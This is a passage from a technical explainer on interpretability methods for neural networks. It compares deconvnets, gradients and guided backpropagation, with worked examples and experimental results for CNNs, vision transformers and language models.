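For the first three layers of this network, a deconvnet gave clear pictures of the patterns that the filters detect, without an input image. For the higher layers, it produced no sharp, recognisable structure. *Striving for Simplicity* attributes this difference to the fact that a lower-layer unit responds to more or less one pattern, while a higher-layer unit responds to many. No single picture can represent them all, so a reasonable reconstruction needs a particular input image to select one of those patterns.

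After training, the researchers replaced the larger filter steps with 2 × 2 max pooling to obtain switches. Without these switches, the deconvnet failed completely in the highest layers. Guided backpropagation, which also uses a record of which ReLUs were active, worked equally well with and without them. This suggests that reconstruction from high layers needs some record of the image, but not necessarily switches.

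The comparison was somewhat unfair to the deconvnet, because the network had been trained without max pooling. But guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet for a network trained with max pooling.

Switches can even make an untrained network's pictures look meaningful. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, applied a deconvnet to a small network with random weights, using a photograph of a tabby cat as input. The resulting picture was noise until they added a max-pooling layer, which made it recognisable. The network had learned nothing about cats, so the cat in the picture must have come from the photograph.

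### Rebuilding a photograph from switches alone

The information in the switches is easier to measure with a decoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the image. In *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016) trained decoders for AlexNet and VGG-16 while leaving the classifiers unchanged. Each decoder mirrored its classifier's layers but learned its own filters.

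When the AlexNet decoder received the correct switches, its reconstructions looked almost perfect, even from the 1,000 class scores, with only slight changes in contrast and colour saturation. For VGG-16, a decoder with the correct switches recovered shapes well from the last pooling layer, while one that always unpooled to a fixed position produced blurry images.

Zhang and colleagues gave their decoder both AlexNet's activations and the exact positions that max pooling discards. They concluded that the activations preserve nearly all the information in an image except those positions, but the decoder may have used the positions to recover much more than location.

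In *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues removed the activations to test how well images could be reconstructed from the switch positions alone. Their forward network had three blocks, each with two convolutions and a 2 × 2 max pooling, and their decoder mirrored it. They put a layer between the two whose output was the same for every image, so that only the switches could pass information to the decoder. They trained it on 40,000 ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 × 128 pixels.

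The decoder still produced recognisable photographs. The table gives the root mean square error, for pixel values between 0 and 1, and the number of bits the switches occupy per colour value. The original photograph uses 8 bits per colour value.

| Filters per layer | Bits per colour value | Error with a random forward network | Error with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.75 | 0.146 | 0.155 |
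| 16 | 3.5 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| 32 | 7 | 0.092 | 0.095 |
| 64 | 14 | 0.074 | – |

With 64 filters per layer, the switches take up more space than the photograph. Training the forward network to classify images changed the reconstruction error little, usually increasing it slightly. The switches of random filters therefore describe an image about as well as those of learned filters.

Switch positions can convey so much because each switch records the result of a comparison. In the small network, filter A's switch at position 4 means that brightness falls more from pixel 4 to pixel 5 than from pixel 3 to pixel 4. Thousands of these comparisons with many filters leave few possibilities for the shapes in the image. We can learn less about contrast from them, since doubling every pixel value in the small network's input moves none of the switches. This may be why the colours looked dull when there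 were few filters, an effect that de La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues could not fully explain.

They argue that Zhang's near-perfect pictures do not prove that the activations preserved the image. This seems right, and the blurrier pictures from decoders with fixed positions are better evidence of what the activations contain. However, the experiment is less informative about deconvnets, because its decoder learned from thousands of photographs how to turn switches into pictures. A deconvnet has no such training and uses the classifier's own filters. The errors in the table show how much information the switches hold, but a deconvnet may use only part of it.

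### Reversing a network with different information

Mahendran and Vedaldi studied backward networks that receive no such training, and varied what these networks know about the image. In their scheme, each layer of the classifier turns its input x into an output y and a record r. The corresponding backward layer turns a signal ŷ from above and the same record into a signal x̂ for the layer below:

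forward: x → (y, r)

backward: (ŷ, r) → x̂

They call r the bottleneck information. They limit it to the smallest record that backpropagation requires, because a backward layer given the entire input could copy the image. A convolution needs no record, because its transpose is the same for every image. Max pooling needs the switches, and a ReLU needs a mask with a 1 for every unit whose input is positive and a 0 for every other unit.

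Three choices then define a backward network. It can unpool to the switches or to the centre of each window, it can apply the ReLU masks or ignore them, and it can apply a ReLU to the backward signal or leave the signal as it is. This gives eight combinations, three of which have names:

| Backward network | Switches | ReLU masks | ReLU on the backward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeConvNet (the deconvnet) | yes | no | yes |
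| SaliNet (ordinary backpropagation) | yes | yes | no |
| DeSaliNet | yes | yes | yes |

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared all eight networks on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in a late layer. The ReLU on the backward signal had the largest effect, and no network recovered the edges without it. The masks made the pictures considerably sharper, while the switches made them only slightly clearer. A network with masks and a backward ReLU but no switches gave an arguably crisper picture than the deconvnet.

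The crisp picture made without switches came from a network that still had the masks, which are another record of the image. A deconvnet doesn't use masks, so if it unpools to the window centres, its picture depends only on the unit and the strength of its activation. That would explain why the deconvnet failed completely without switches in *Striving for Simplicity*. A sharp picture also doesn't necessarily resemble the photograph, because a backward ReLU can sharpen edges but has no record of where they were.

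To measure how much information each record contains, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to rebuild the image from the classifier's output together with the switches, the masks or both. The error with switches alone was 36% lower than with masks alone. Using both reduced the error by 15% compared with switches alone and by 46% compared with masks alone. The switches therefore contained more information about the image, even though the masks did more to sharpen the images produced by the untrained backward networks.

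Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the switches and masks to the phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase determines where its crests lie. The edges of an image remain recognisable if the amplitudes are randomised and the phases are kept. Switches and masks likewise record where units were active but not how strongly, and the backward ReLU preserves the sign of the signal. When the chosen activation was replaced with random positive numbers, the deconvnet and DeSaliNet produced pictures similar to such a phase-only image.

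### Changing the unit but keeping the switches

The most direct test of a projection is to change the unit it is supposed to explain. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the switches and masks from one photograph of a house and started the backward pass from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all units. They did this for AlexNet's last pooling layer and for its class scores. The pictures barely differed for any of the three named networks, particularly for the class scores, so they concluded that none of these networks describes an individual deep unit well.

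Even the position of a pattern can be misleading. A projection from the last pooling layer covers only part of the image because a unit can receive signals only from a limited area, called its receptive field, not because the unit selected that part. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw projections concentrate in the middle of this area even when they used random weights, so the concentration comes from the network's architecture.

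The switches also did not make a deconvnet focus on the main object. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the projections of the highest class score and a standard segmentation algorithm to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 photographs. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the result and the true object region by the total area the two covered. For AlexNet, the average overlap was 57.1% with SaliNet, 55.6% with DeSaliNet and 48.3% with the deconvnet. Using the same blurred spot for every photograph gave 46.3%. The deconvnet has switches but no masks, so masks seem necessary to pick out the object.

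### How much of the picture belongs to the activation?

In the small network, the activation sets the strength of the reconstruction, the switch sets its position, and the filter supplies the pattern of a bright pixel followed by a dark one. Filter A's second activation is 2 for the original image and 3 for the image (0, 1, 3, 0, 0). Combining the original image's activation with the other image's switches gives (0, 0, 2, −2, 0), and the opposite combination gives (0, 0, 0, 3, −3).

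In a deeper network, the switches also affect the pattern, because they determine how the lower-layer filters are arranged. Zeiler and Fergus show nine projections for each feature map. All nine start from the same map and pass through the same filters, and the activation only scales the result, so any difference in shape between them must come from the switches, apart from effects at the image border. Zeiler and Fergus describe the switches as "preserving the structure of the stimulus".

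The similarities among the nine pictures are harder to attribute. They could come from the feature map's own filters, or from switches that are similar because the nine photographs are similar. In the lowest layers, they come mostly from the filters, since the all-convolutional network gave clear pictures there without any switches. In deep layers, the house experiment suggests that they come mostly from the switches, because another unit gave almost the same picture with the same switches. A sharp projection of a deep unit is therefore good evidence of what the photograph contains within the unit's receptive field, but weak evidence of which details the unit responds to.

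The house experiment is limited because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the pictures by eye and could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's modified AlexNet. Their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than Zeiler and Fergus's, and differences between units might be more visible in the modified network. Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square test cannot settle this, because it would not distinguish between two units that respond to different details of the same region.

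## How does deconvolution differ from the gradient, and which networks does each suit?

Simonyan and colleagues compared a deconvnet with an ordinary backward pass layer by layer and showed that the two perform almost the same computation. At a convolution, both apply the transposed convolution, which Simonyan and colleagues write as an equivalent convolution with the flipped filter. For example, filter A of the small network is (1, −1). Sliding the flipped filter (−1, 1) along the signal (0, 0, 0, 2), with a zero added at each end, gives (0, 0, 0, 2, −2). Placing a copy of (1, −1), multiplied by 2, at position 4 gives the same result. At a max pooling layer, both put the value at the position recorded by the switch.

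Deconvolution and the gradient differ only in how they pass a signal backward through a ReLU. The gradient passes the signal if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes it if the signal itself is positive, regardless of that input.

Simonyan and colleagues conclude that the gradient generalises the deconvnet, because it can start from any layer, including the fully connected layer that produces the class scores. This is slightly overstated, because neither method's ReLU rule is a special case of the other's. In the lowest layers, the results often agree. The deconvnet's projection of filter A's second pooled unit was (0, 0, 0, 2, −2), which is that unit's gradient, (0, 0, 0, 1, −1), times its activation of 2. Only one ReLU lies between this unit and the pixels, and both rules passed the signal through it because the ReLU was active and the signal was positive.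 A higher unit has more ReLUs below it where the two rules can give different results.

### Three rules for one layer

*Striving for Simplicity* combined the two conditions in a third method, guided backpropagation, which passes a signal only if both hold. Mahendran and Vedaldi's DeSaliNet uses the same rule. In the formulas below, z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass, s is the signal arriving from the layer above, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

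| Method | Signal passed down through a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Gradient | s · 1(z > 0) |
| Deconvnet | s · 1(s > 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | s · 1(z > 0) · 1(s > 0) |

Some surveys describe the deconvnet's rule slightly wrongly. Ayyar and colleagues state it as a condition on the ReLU's forward output, but that output is positive exactly when the input is, so their version is the same as the gradient's rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as adding a condition to the gradient's rule, but only guided backpropagation does.

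Tracing the small network's class score back to the input shows all the differences between the methods. Each method starts with a signal of 1 at the score. After unpooling, the signals are (1, 0, 0, 2) for filter A and (0, −1, 0, 0) for filter B, so only three positions have nonzero signals.

| | A, position 1 | B, position 2 | A, position 4 | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input z | −1 | 2 | 2 | |
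| Signal s from above | 1 | −1 | 2 | |
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | 2 | (0, 1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 0 | 2 | (1, −1, 0, 2, −2) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 2, −2) |

All three methods agree on the falling edge at pixels 4 and 5. Filter A detects falls in brightness, so its window at position 1 was inactive, because brightness rises from pixel 1 to pixel 2. The deconvnet still lets the signal through, because the output weight for this window is positive, and draws a falling edge at pixels 1 and 2, where the image has a rising one. Guided backpropagation avoids this error because it also blocks the signal at windows that were inactive in the forward pass.

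At B's position 2, the unit is active but has an output weight of −1. The gradient keeps this negative signal, which gives pixel 2 a derivative of 1 and pixel 3 a derivative of −1. The other two methods drop it. As a result, pixel 2 has a value of 1 in the gradient map and −1 in the deconvnet map.

### What disappears with the negative signals

*Striving for Simplicity* justifies the extra condition by noting that negative signals belong to units that decrease the activation being visualised. Dropping them is reasonable for showing what excites a unit, but much riskier for explaining a class score, because the map then omits evidence against the class. Suppose filter B's first output weight were −100 instead of −1. The class score would fall from 2 to −196 and the gradient would become (0, 100, −100, 2, −2), but the deconvnet and guided maps would not change.

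Both modified methods also lose some evidence for the class. Brightening pixel 2 raises the score because it weakens the rise in brightness that filter B penalises. This effect passes through two negative weights, and both methods discard the signal at the first one they reach, so guided backpropagation gives pixel 2 a value of 0.

The saturating function from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), is a more extreme case because its only ReLU has a weight of −1. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation therefore give both inputs a value of 0 everywhere, even at (0.4, 0.4), where both derivatives are 1. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that both methods, like the gradient, violate Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that an input get a nonzero share if changing it alone changes the output. In this example, the gradient violates the requirement only where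 the function is flat.

In this example, the gradient is also the only one of the three methods whose map gives the class score when multiplied by the pixel values and summed. Its total is 2, while the deconvnet gives 3 and guided backpropagation gives 4. The network is small enough to explain these differences. The 4 is filter A's contribution without filter B's −2, and the deconvnet's 3 also includes the −1 that the ReLU had blocked at A's first position. With more layers, the totals can no longer be explained this way. Guided backpropagation drops negative signals at every ReLU, and because activations are never negative, each drop can only increase the total (in a network without biases).

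The values also don't predict the effect of a small change to the input. Brightening pixel 3 by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, but both modified maps have a 0 at that pixel. *Striving for Simplicity* describes these methods as computing an "imputed" gradient rather than a true one.

Running guided backpropagation on the negated class score recovers part of the missing evidence. In the small network this gives (0, −1, 1, 0, 0), which is the pattern that counts against the class, with the opposite sign from the gradient. Subtracting it from the guided map for the score itself gives the gradient, (0, 1, −1, 2, −2). The subtraction works here because the network has only one layer of ReLUs. In a deeper network, the two passes drop different signals at each layer, and their difference is generally not the gradient.

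In return, people get a cleaner picture. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues compared several methods on two photographs with VGG-16 and judged guided backpropagation the sharpest. Ayyar and colleagues found it only slightly sharper than the gradient for a 34-layer ResNet.

### Where the deconvnet's rules apply

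The deconvnet requires ReLUs to determine which signals pass and max pooling to supply its switches, whereas the gradient can be computed for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, including ReLU networks.

Both the gradient and deconvolution work with residual connections. In the backward pass, one copy of the signal goes through the layers by the usual rules, a second copy skips them unchanged, and the two are added. Grün and colleagues ran guided backpropagation on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and a 101-layer ResNet, whose top-1 errors on ImageNet were 41.8%, 34.2%, 28.5% and 23.4%. They observed that networks with lower errors had more sharply focused maps and took this as a sign of better features. However, the comparison shows only two photographs, a wombat and a space shuttle. The backward pass also goes through different layers in each network, which could itself affect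 sharpness.

Guided backpropagation is still used for networks of this kind, on other data as well as photographs. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applied it to a classifier of heart recordings.

Many newer networks have no ReLUs. They use smooth activation functions, mainly the GELU and the SiLU:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

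Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both factors rise smoothly from 0 to 1, so these functions resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls smooth activations the norm in modern architectures. Of the six image classifiers it tests, two use GELU, two use SiLU, one (a ResNet) uses ReLU, and one mixes ReLU with smooth parts.

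The deconvnet's rule has no obvious counterpart for these functions, because they don't divide units into active and inactive ones. For an input of −1, the GELU still outputs −0.16, and its derivative is −0.08. Multiplying by that derivative in the backward pass turns a positive signal from the layer above into a small negative one. Someone adapting the rule would have to choose whether to test the sign before or after this multiplication.

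Captum, an explanation library for the PyTorch framework, offers the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. For guided backpropagation and deconvolution, it runs ordinary backpropagation and changes the signal only at layers of PyTorch's ReLU class. If a network uses GELUs and has no such layers, a user who asks for a deconvolution map gets the plain gradient. Captum reports no error, and it prints the same warning about setting hooks on ReLU activations whether or not the network has any.

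The same thing can happen in a ReLU network. According to Captum's documentation page *Deconvolution*, the override does not work properly if a programmer calls the ReLU as a function instead of defining it as a layer. A simple check is to compare a deconvolution map with the plain gradient, since identical maps would suggest that the override never took effect. Xplique and the explanation tools of MindSpore, another deep learning framework, also offer both methods.

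### Gates instead of derivatives

Several recent methods modify the backward pass for smooth activations, but they don't drop negative signals. They treat an activation function as its input z multiplied by a gate. The gate is Φ(z) for the GELU, σ(z) for the SiLU, and 1 or 0 for the ReLU. The derivative of the GELU is Φ(z) + z · φ(z), where φ is the normal density. The second term accounts for how the gate changes with z. Leaving it out means multiplying the signal by the gate alone.

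Replacing the small network's ReLUs with GELUs shows the effect. Filter A's activations become (−0.159, −0.046, 0.841, 1.954), and max pooling picks position 2 in the first window because −0.046 is larger than −0.159. The class score is 1.91 instead of 2.

| Backward step at the GELU | Map | Sum of map times pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | (0, 1, −1, 2.17, −2.17) | 2.34 |
| Gate only | (0, 1, −1, 1.95, −1.95) | 1.91 |

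The derivative still correctly describes the effect of a small change. But gradient times input no longer adds up to the class score, even though the network has no biases, because doubling the input of a GELU does not double its output. Replacing the GELU's derivative with its gate in the backward pass makes the products add up to the score again.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses gates with an adjustable softness τ, such as Φ(z/τ) for the GELU, and also applies this gate to ReLUs. At filter A's position 1 in the original network, where z is −1, the gate with τ = 1 would pass 16% of the signal, whereas the gradient passes none of it and the deconvnet passes all of it. The gate shrinks a signal without changing its sign, so evidence against the class remains in the map.

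### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It then repeatedly applies attention, which replaces each token with a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens, using weights that also depend on the tokens. The gradient can be computed through all of these steps without a special rule. The deconvnet has rules for ReLUs and max pooling, which a typical vision transformer doesn't use, but no rule for attention weights.

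However, gradient times input overcounts contributions in attention layers. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, giving an output of 2. The derivative is 4 for the weight and 0.5 for the value, so each is assigned 2, and the total is 4, twice the output. In normalisation layers, the method undercounts them. Dividing the pair (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). The derivatives of the first output are 0.128 and −0.096, so the products are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero although the output is 0.6.

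Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide a class score among the inputs one layer at a time, fixes both problems by changing the backward rules. *HiLRP* (2026) does this for vision transformers by treating the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation layer as constants during the backward pass. In the examples, the value then gets the whole 2, and the normalised pair gets 0.6 and 0. HiLRP passes relevance through a GELU unchanged, which amounts to using the gate, and multiplies the modified gradient by the input.

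Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, describe the common principle. They write every layer of a vision transformer as an input-dependent matrix or gate applied to the input, plus a constant. One part of the derivative then treats the matrix or gate as fixed, and the other comes from how it changes with the input. They keep only the first part because the second is unstable under small changes to the image. They also want to explain the prediction itself rather than its sensitivity to tiny changes, which is what sensitivity analysis measures. DAVE averages the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, then multiplies it by the pixel values.

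The table gives their results for one localisation measure, the percentage of cases in which the pixel with the highest value lay on the object. The four networks are vision transformers of the same size, trained in different ways.

| Network | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 60.2 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 30.3 | 30.2 | 36.1 | 63.5 |
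| DeiT-III-B/16 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 65.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 51.3 |

SmoothGrad hardly improves on gradient times input here, so averaging over noisy copies can't be the main reason for DAVE's advantage. However, the measure rewards maps that highlight the object, so it would penalise an accurate map of a network that relies on the background. Wróbel and colleagues describe the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as earlier work but leave both out of the experiments.

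### Language models

A language model turns each token, here a word or part of a word, into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A backward pass gives a derivative for each of these numbers, but readers want one score per token. Sensitivity analysis adds the squares:

R_t = Σ_d (∂f/∂x_{t,d})²

where x_{t,d} is number d in the embedding of token t. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, used this score for words. It is the squared length of the token's part of the gradient, so the scores of several tokens can be added to score a whole word or sentence. If a word consists of two tokens whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, its score is 9 + 16 = 25. The lengths themselves don't add up in this way, because the combined gradient has a length of 5, not 7.

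*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the length of a token's gradient without squaring it, which ranks tokens in the same order as the squared length. It mentions earlier work that summed the absolute values of the gradient's components, which can rank tokens differently. It also calls the length a token's "overall contribution" to the log probability of the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) more carefully treats the gradient as a measure of sensitivity and multiplies it by the embedding to estimate importance.

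The 2016 experiment used a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with an accuracy of 80.19%. Arras, Horn and colleagues deleted words from correctly classified posts, highest scores first, by setting their embeddings to zero. Accuracy fell clearly faster when they ranked words by squared gradients than when they deleted words at random, so the squared gradients found relevant words. It fell faster still when they used LRP. For misclassified posts, they first deleted the words with the lowest scores for the correct topic. LRP corrected many of the errors this way, because its lowest scores are negative and mark words that count against the topic. Squared gradients helped less than random deletion, because their lowest scores mark words that hardly matter.

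Transformer language models are a harder test. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used about 29,000 examples in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They traced the difference between the two forms' scores back to the tokens. The verb's subject determines the right form, so a good method should rank the subject highly. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens, counting only examples the model got right. For the gradient, they tried summing absolute values and summing squares, and reported the better result.

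| Model | Gradient | Gradient times input | Best LRP-type method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 77.5% | 29.2% | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| BERT large | 55.5% | 21.2% | 64.1% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 59.2% | 26.2% | 86.7% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 57.9% | 32.1% | 88.5% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3% | 36.5% | 88.4% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.5% | 37.7% | 88.5% | 24.1% |

The LRP-type methods include ALTI-Logit, a related way of dividing up the score that did best on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. The gradient was as good as any method on the smaller BERT model, but barely better than chance on the two Llama models, the newest of the six. Arras, Puri and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ so much, because most of their components are similar.

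Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a different test in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They set the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the probability of the correct next token, which should fall. Then they kept those tokens and set the rest to zero, so the probability should stay high. The table gives the second result minus the first, combined over different numbers of tokens, for factual statements, questions about a paragraph, and film reviews.

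| Method | Facts | Questions | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The gradient was worse than random on two of the three datasets. The last row shows the paper's own method, which traces the next token's score backwards in a single pass. Llama's feed-forward layers multiply a SiLU output by another function of the input. In these layers, the method replaces the SiLU's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input, which is again the gate.

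Setting an embedding to zero is a large change, so this test disadvantages the gradient, which measures the effect of small changes. But the gradient did almost as badly on Llama models in the verb test, which involves no deletions. Part of the difficulty may be that a token, unlike a pixel, cannot change slightly. A small step away from the embedding of "dog" usually doesn't reach the embedding of another word, so the derivative describes inputs that the model never receives.

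Gradients remain attractive for language models because they need only one backward pass. *GRAIL* (2026) uses them in reinforcement learning, multiplying gradients by activations to decide how much weight different parts of a model's answer get. It uses this product partly because integrated gradients would take more computation.

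## Do deconvolutional reconstructions explain the decision or recover the image?

A method that explains class scores should produce a different map for each class. Nie and colleagues tested this by tracing the highest class score and several random others back through a trained VGG-16, using a photograph of a tabby cat. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation gave much cleaner maps that hardly changed. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the maps for two random classes was also much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods.

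In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, which made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two maps stayed almost the same. Gradients fluctuate even between nearly identical images, so the change in the gradient map is weaker evidence than it seems. The stability of the other two maps is stronger evidence, because the network's answer had changed completely.

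The backward rules alone don't guarantee this insensitivity. In the small network, the guided maps for the class score and the negated score have no pixels in common. But that network has only two filters, and Nie and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to averaging over many filters.

### Why a random network redraws its input

Their explanation starts with an untrained network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU, and an output layer that computes the class scores. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Let w be a filter, y the image patch it covers, and v the output weight that connects the filter's response at this patch to the class score. The response w·y is the sum of the products of the filter's weights and the patch's pixels.

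In the backward pass, each filter adds a copy of itself to the patch, multiplied by v. Guided backpropagation includes the copy only if both v and w·y are positive. The result therefore depends on the average of the filters that respond positively to y.

To find out, split each filter into a part along y and a part perpendicular to y. Only the first part affects the response, so selecting for a positive response does not favour any perpendicular direction, and the perpendicular parts average to zero. The part along y has a length a, which is normally distributed with standard deviation c and counts only when it is positive. Its average is

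∫₀^∞ a · e^(−a²/(2c²)) / (c√(2π)) da = c/√(2π)

Multiplying this length by the unit vector y/‖y‖ gives the average filter:

c · y / (‖y‖√(2π))

This vector points in the same direction as the patch. Each filter is random, but those that respond positively to the patch add up to an image of it.

The second factor comes from the output weights. The average of v, counting negative values as zero, is also c/√(2π). This average is the same for every class, so the choice of class does not affect the average picture.

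| Method | Average factor from the output weights | Average factor from the filters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | c·y/(‖y‖√(2π)) | 0 |
| Deconvnet | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | c·y/(‖y‖√(2π)) | c²·y/(2π‖y‖) |

The gradient keeps negative output weights, which cancel the positive ones. The deconvnet drops the negative weights but includes every filter regardless of its response, so the filters cancel each other out. Both methods leave random noise, and only guided backpropagation recovers the image.

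The formula contains y/‖y‖ rather than y, so a faint patch comes out as strong as a bright one. The proof that the method recovers the image itself assumes that all patches have the same length ‖y‖. Nie and colleagues present this as an ideal case, and photographs don't satisfy it. For the row (0, 1, 3, 2, 0) with patches of two pixels, adding up the vectors y/‖y‖ gives (0, 1.32, 1.78, 1.55, 0). The order of brightness is right, but pixel 3 is 1.35 times as bright as pixel 2 instead of three times. The calculation therefore predicts a recognisable image with evened-out contrast.

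It also requires enough filters for the averages to be accurate. Nie and colleagues estimate that, leaving out some other factors, an error below ε requires about p/ε² filters with p weights each. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires thousands of filters at most. A fully connected unit covers the whole image, so for a 224 × 224-pixel colour image it has 150,528 weights, which raises the estimate more than 5,000-fold.

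In experiments on networks with random weights, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a cat from a convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, but noise from a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image of 64 × 64 pixels, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The clear pictures depend on small filters as well as on the backward rule.

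### What max pooling changes for the deconvnet

Adding a max-pooling layer after the ReLU makes the deconvnet select mostly filters that responded positively to their patches. Unpooling sends each signal to the position of the largest value in a window, and that value is positive unless every unit in the window is inactive. If each unit were active half the time, independently of its neighbours, all four units would be inactive in only one of sixteen 2 × 2 windows. The average selected filter therefore again points in the direction of the patch, which is why the deconvnet needed max pooling to produce a recognisable image of a cat with random weights.

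The two methods still differ in windows where every unit is inactive. The deconvnet passes a signal through these windows, which is how it drew a false edge in the small network, but guided backpropagation does not. Neither method sends a signal to active units that have a stronger neighbour in their window. Adding filters would make guided backpropagation's averages as accurate as one likes, but it would not remove the deconvnet's errors. Nie and colleagues suggest that such imperfect selection may explain the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet pictures.

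### From random to trained networks

In a deep random network, the signal that reaches the first layer is a sum of many random terms. Nie and colleagues argue that it is approximately normal with mean 0, like the output weights above, so the same calculation applies. In a random VGG-16, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced the fine details of the photograph, while the gradient gave noise.

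This extension treats the signals as independent of the activations, which is doubtful after several layers. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out that guided backpropagation makes the signal resemble the activations of each layer it passes through. They prove that in a layer whose units have perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, this resemblance makes the signal passed back match the layer's input more closely. Errors from one layer therefore need not ruin the reconstruction further down.

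The weights need not be normally distributed to reproduce the image, as long as they favour no direction. In VGG-16, random weights drawn from a ring-shaped distribution reproduced the image about as well as normal ones. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours diagonal directions, reproduced it less well and distorted the colours.

Trained filters favour certain directions. Those in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so uniform patches of the image are lost, and later convolutional layers remove more. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the effect in trained networks as partial image recovery.

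Nie and colleagues also explain why this partial picture hardly depends on the class. In VGG-16's first fully connected layer, the weights of two randomly chosen units had very similar histograms. They infer that tracing back any unit in this layer gives almost the same picture, so the choice of class only changes how the backward pass weights these nearly identical pictures. This inference is weak, because two units can have the same histogram of weights but attach their large weights to completely different inputs.

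Their experiments support the conclusion better. They gave VGG-16 its trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As more convolutional layers received trained weights, the guided map lost more of the background. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Training therefore affects the map mainly through the convolutional layers, which all classes share.

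### Randomising the weights and the labels

A similar idea became a general test of heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map is useless for debugging a network if it stays the same when the network changes. Their first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the map at each stage with the original. A variant randomises one layer at a time, keeping the others trained.

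The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them. The network memorises over 95% of the wrong labels, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. A map that shows what a network learned about how images relate to classes should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The results varied by method:

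- The gradient map changed substantially in both tests. So did Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap that combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps using the class score's gradients.
- Guided backpropagation showed no change in the weight test. With shuffled labels its map did change, but it still highlighted most of the digit.
- Gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. The signs, however, no longer matched the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random.

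The last result also matters for squared or absolute scores, which discard the signs and so can hide the part of a map that has changed. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and some looked strikingly similar. A map that outlines the object is therefore not evidence that the map depends on what the network learned.

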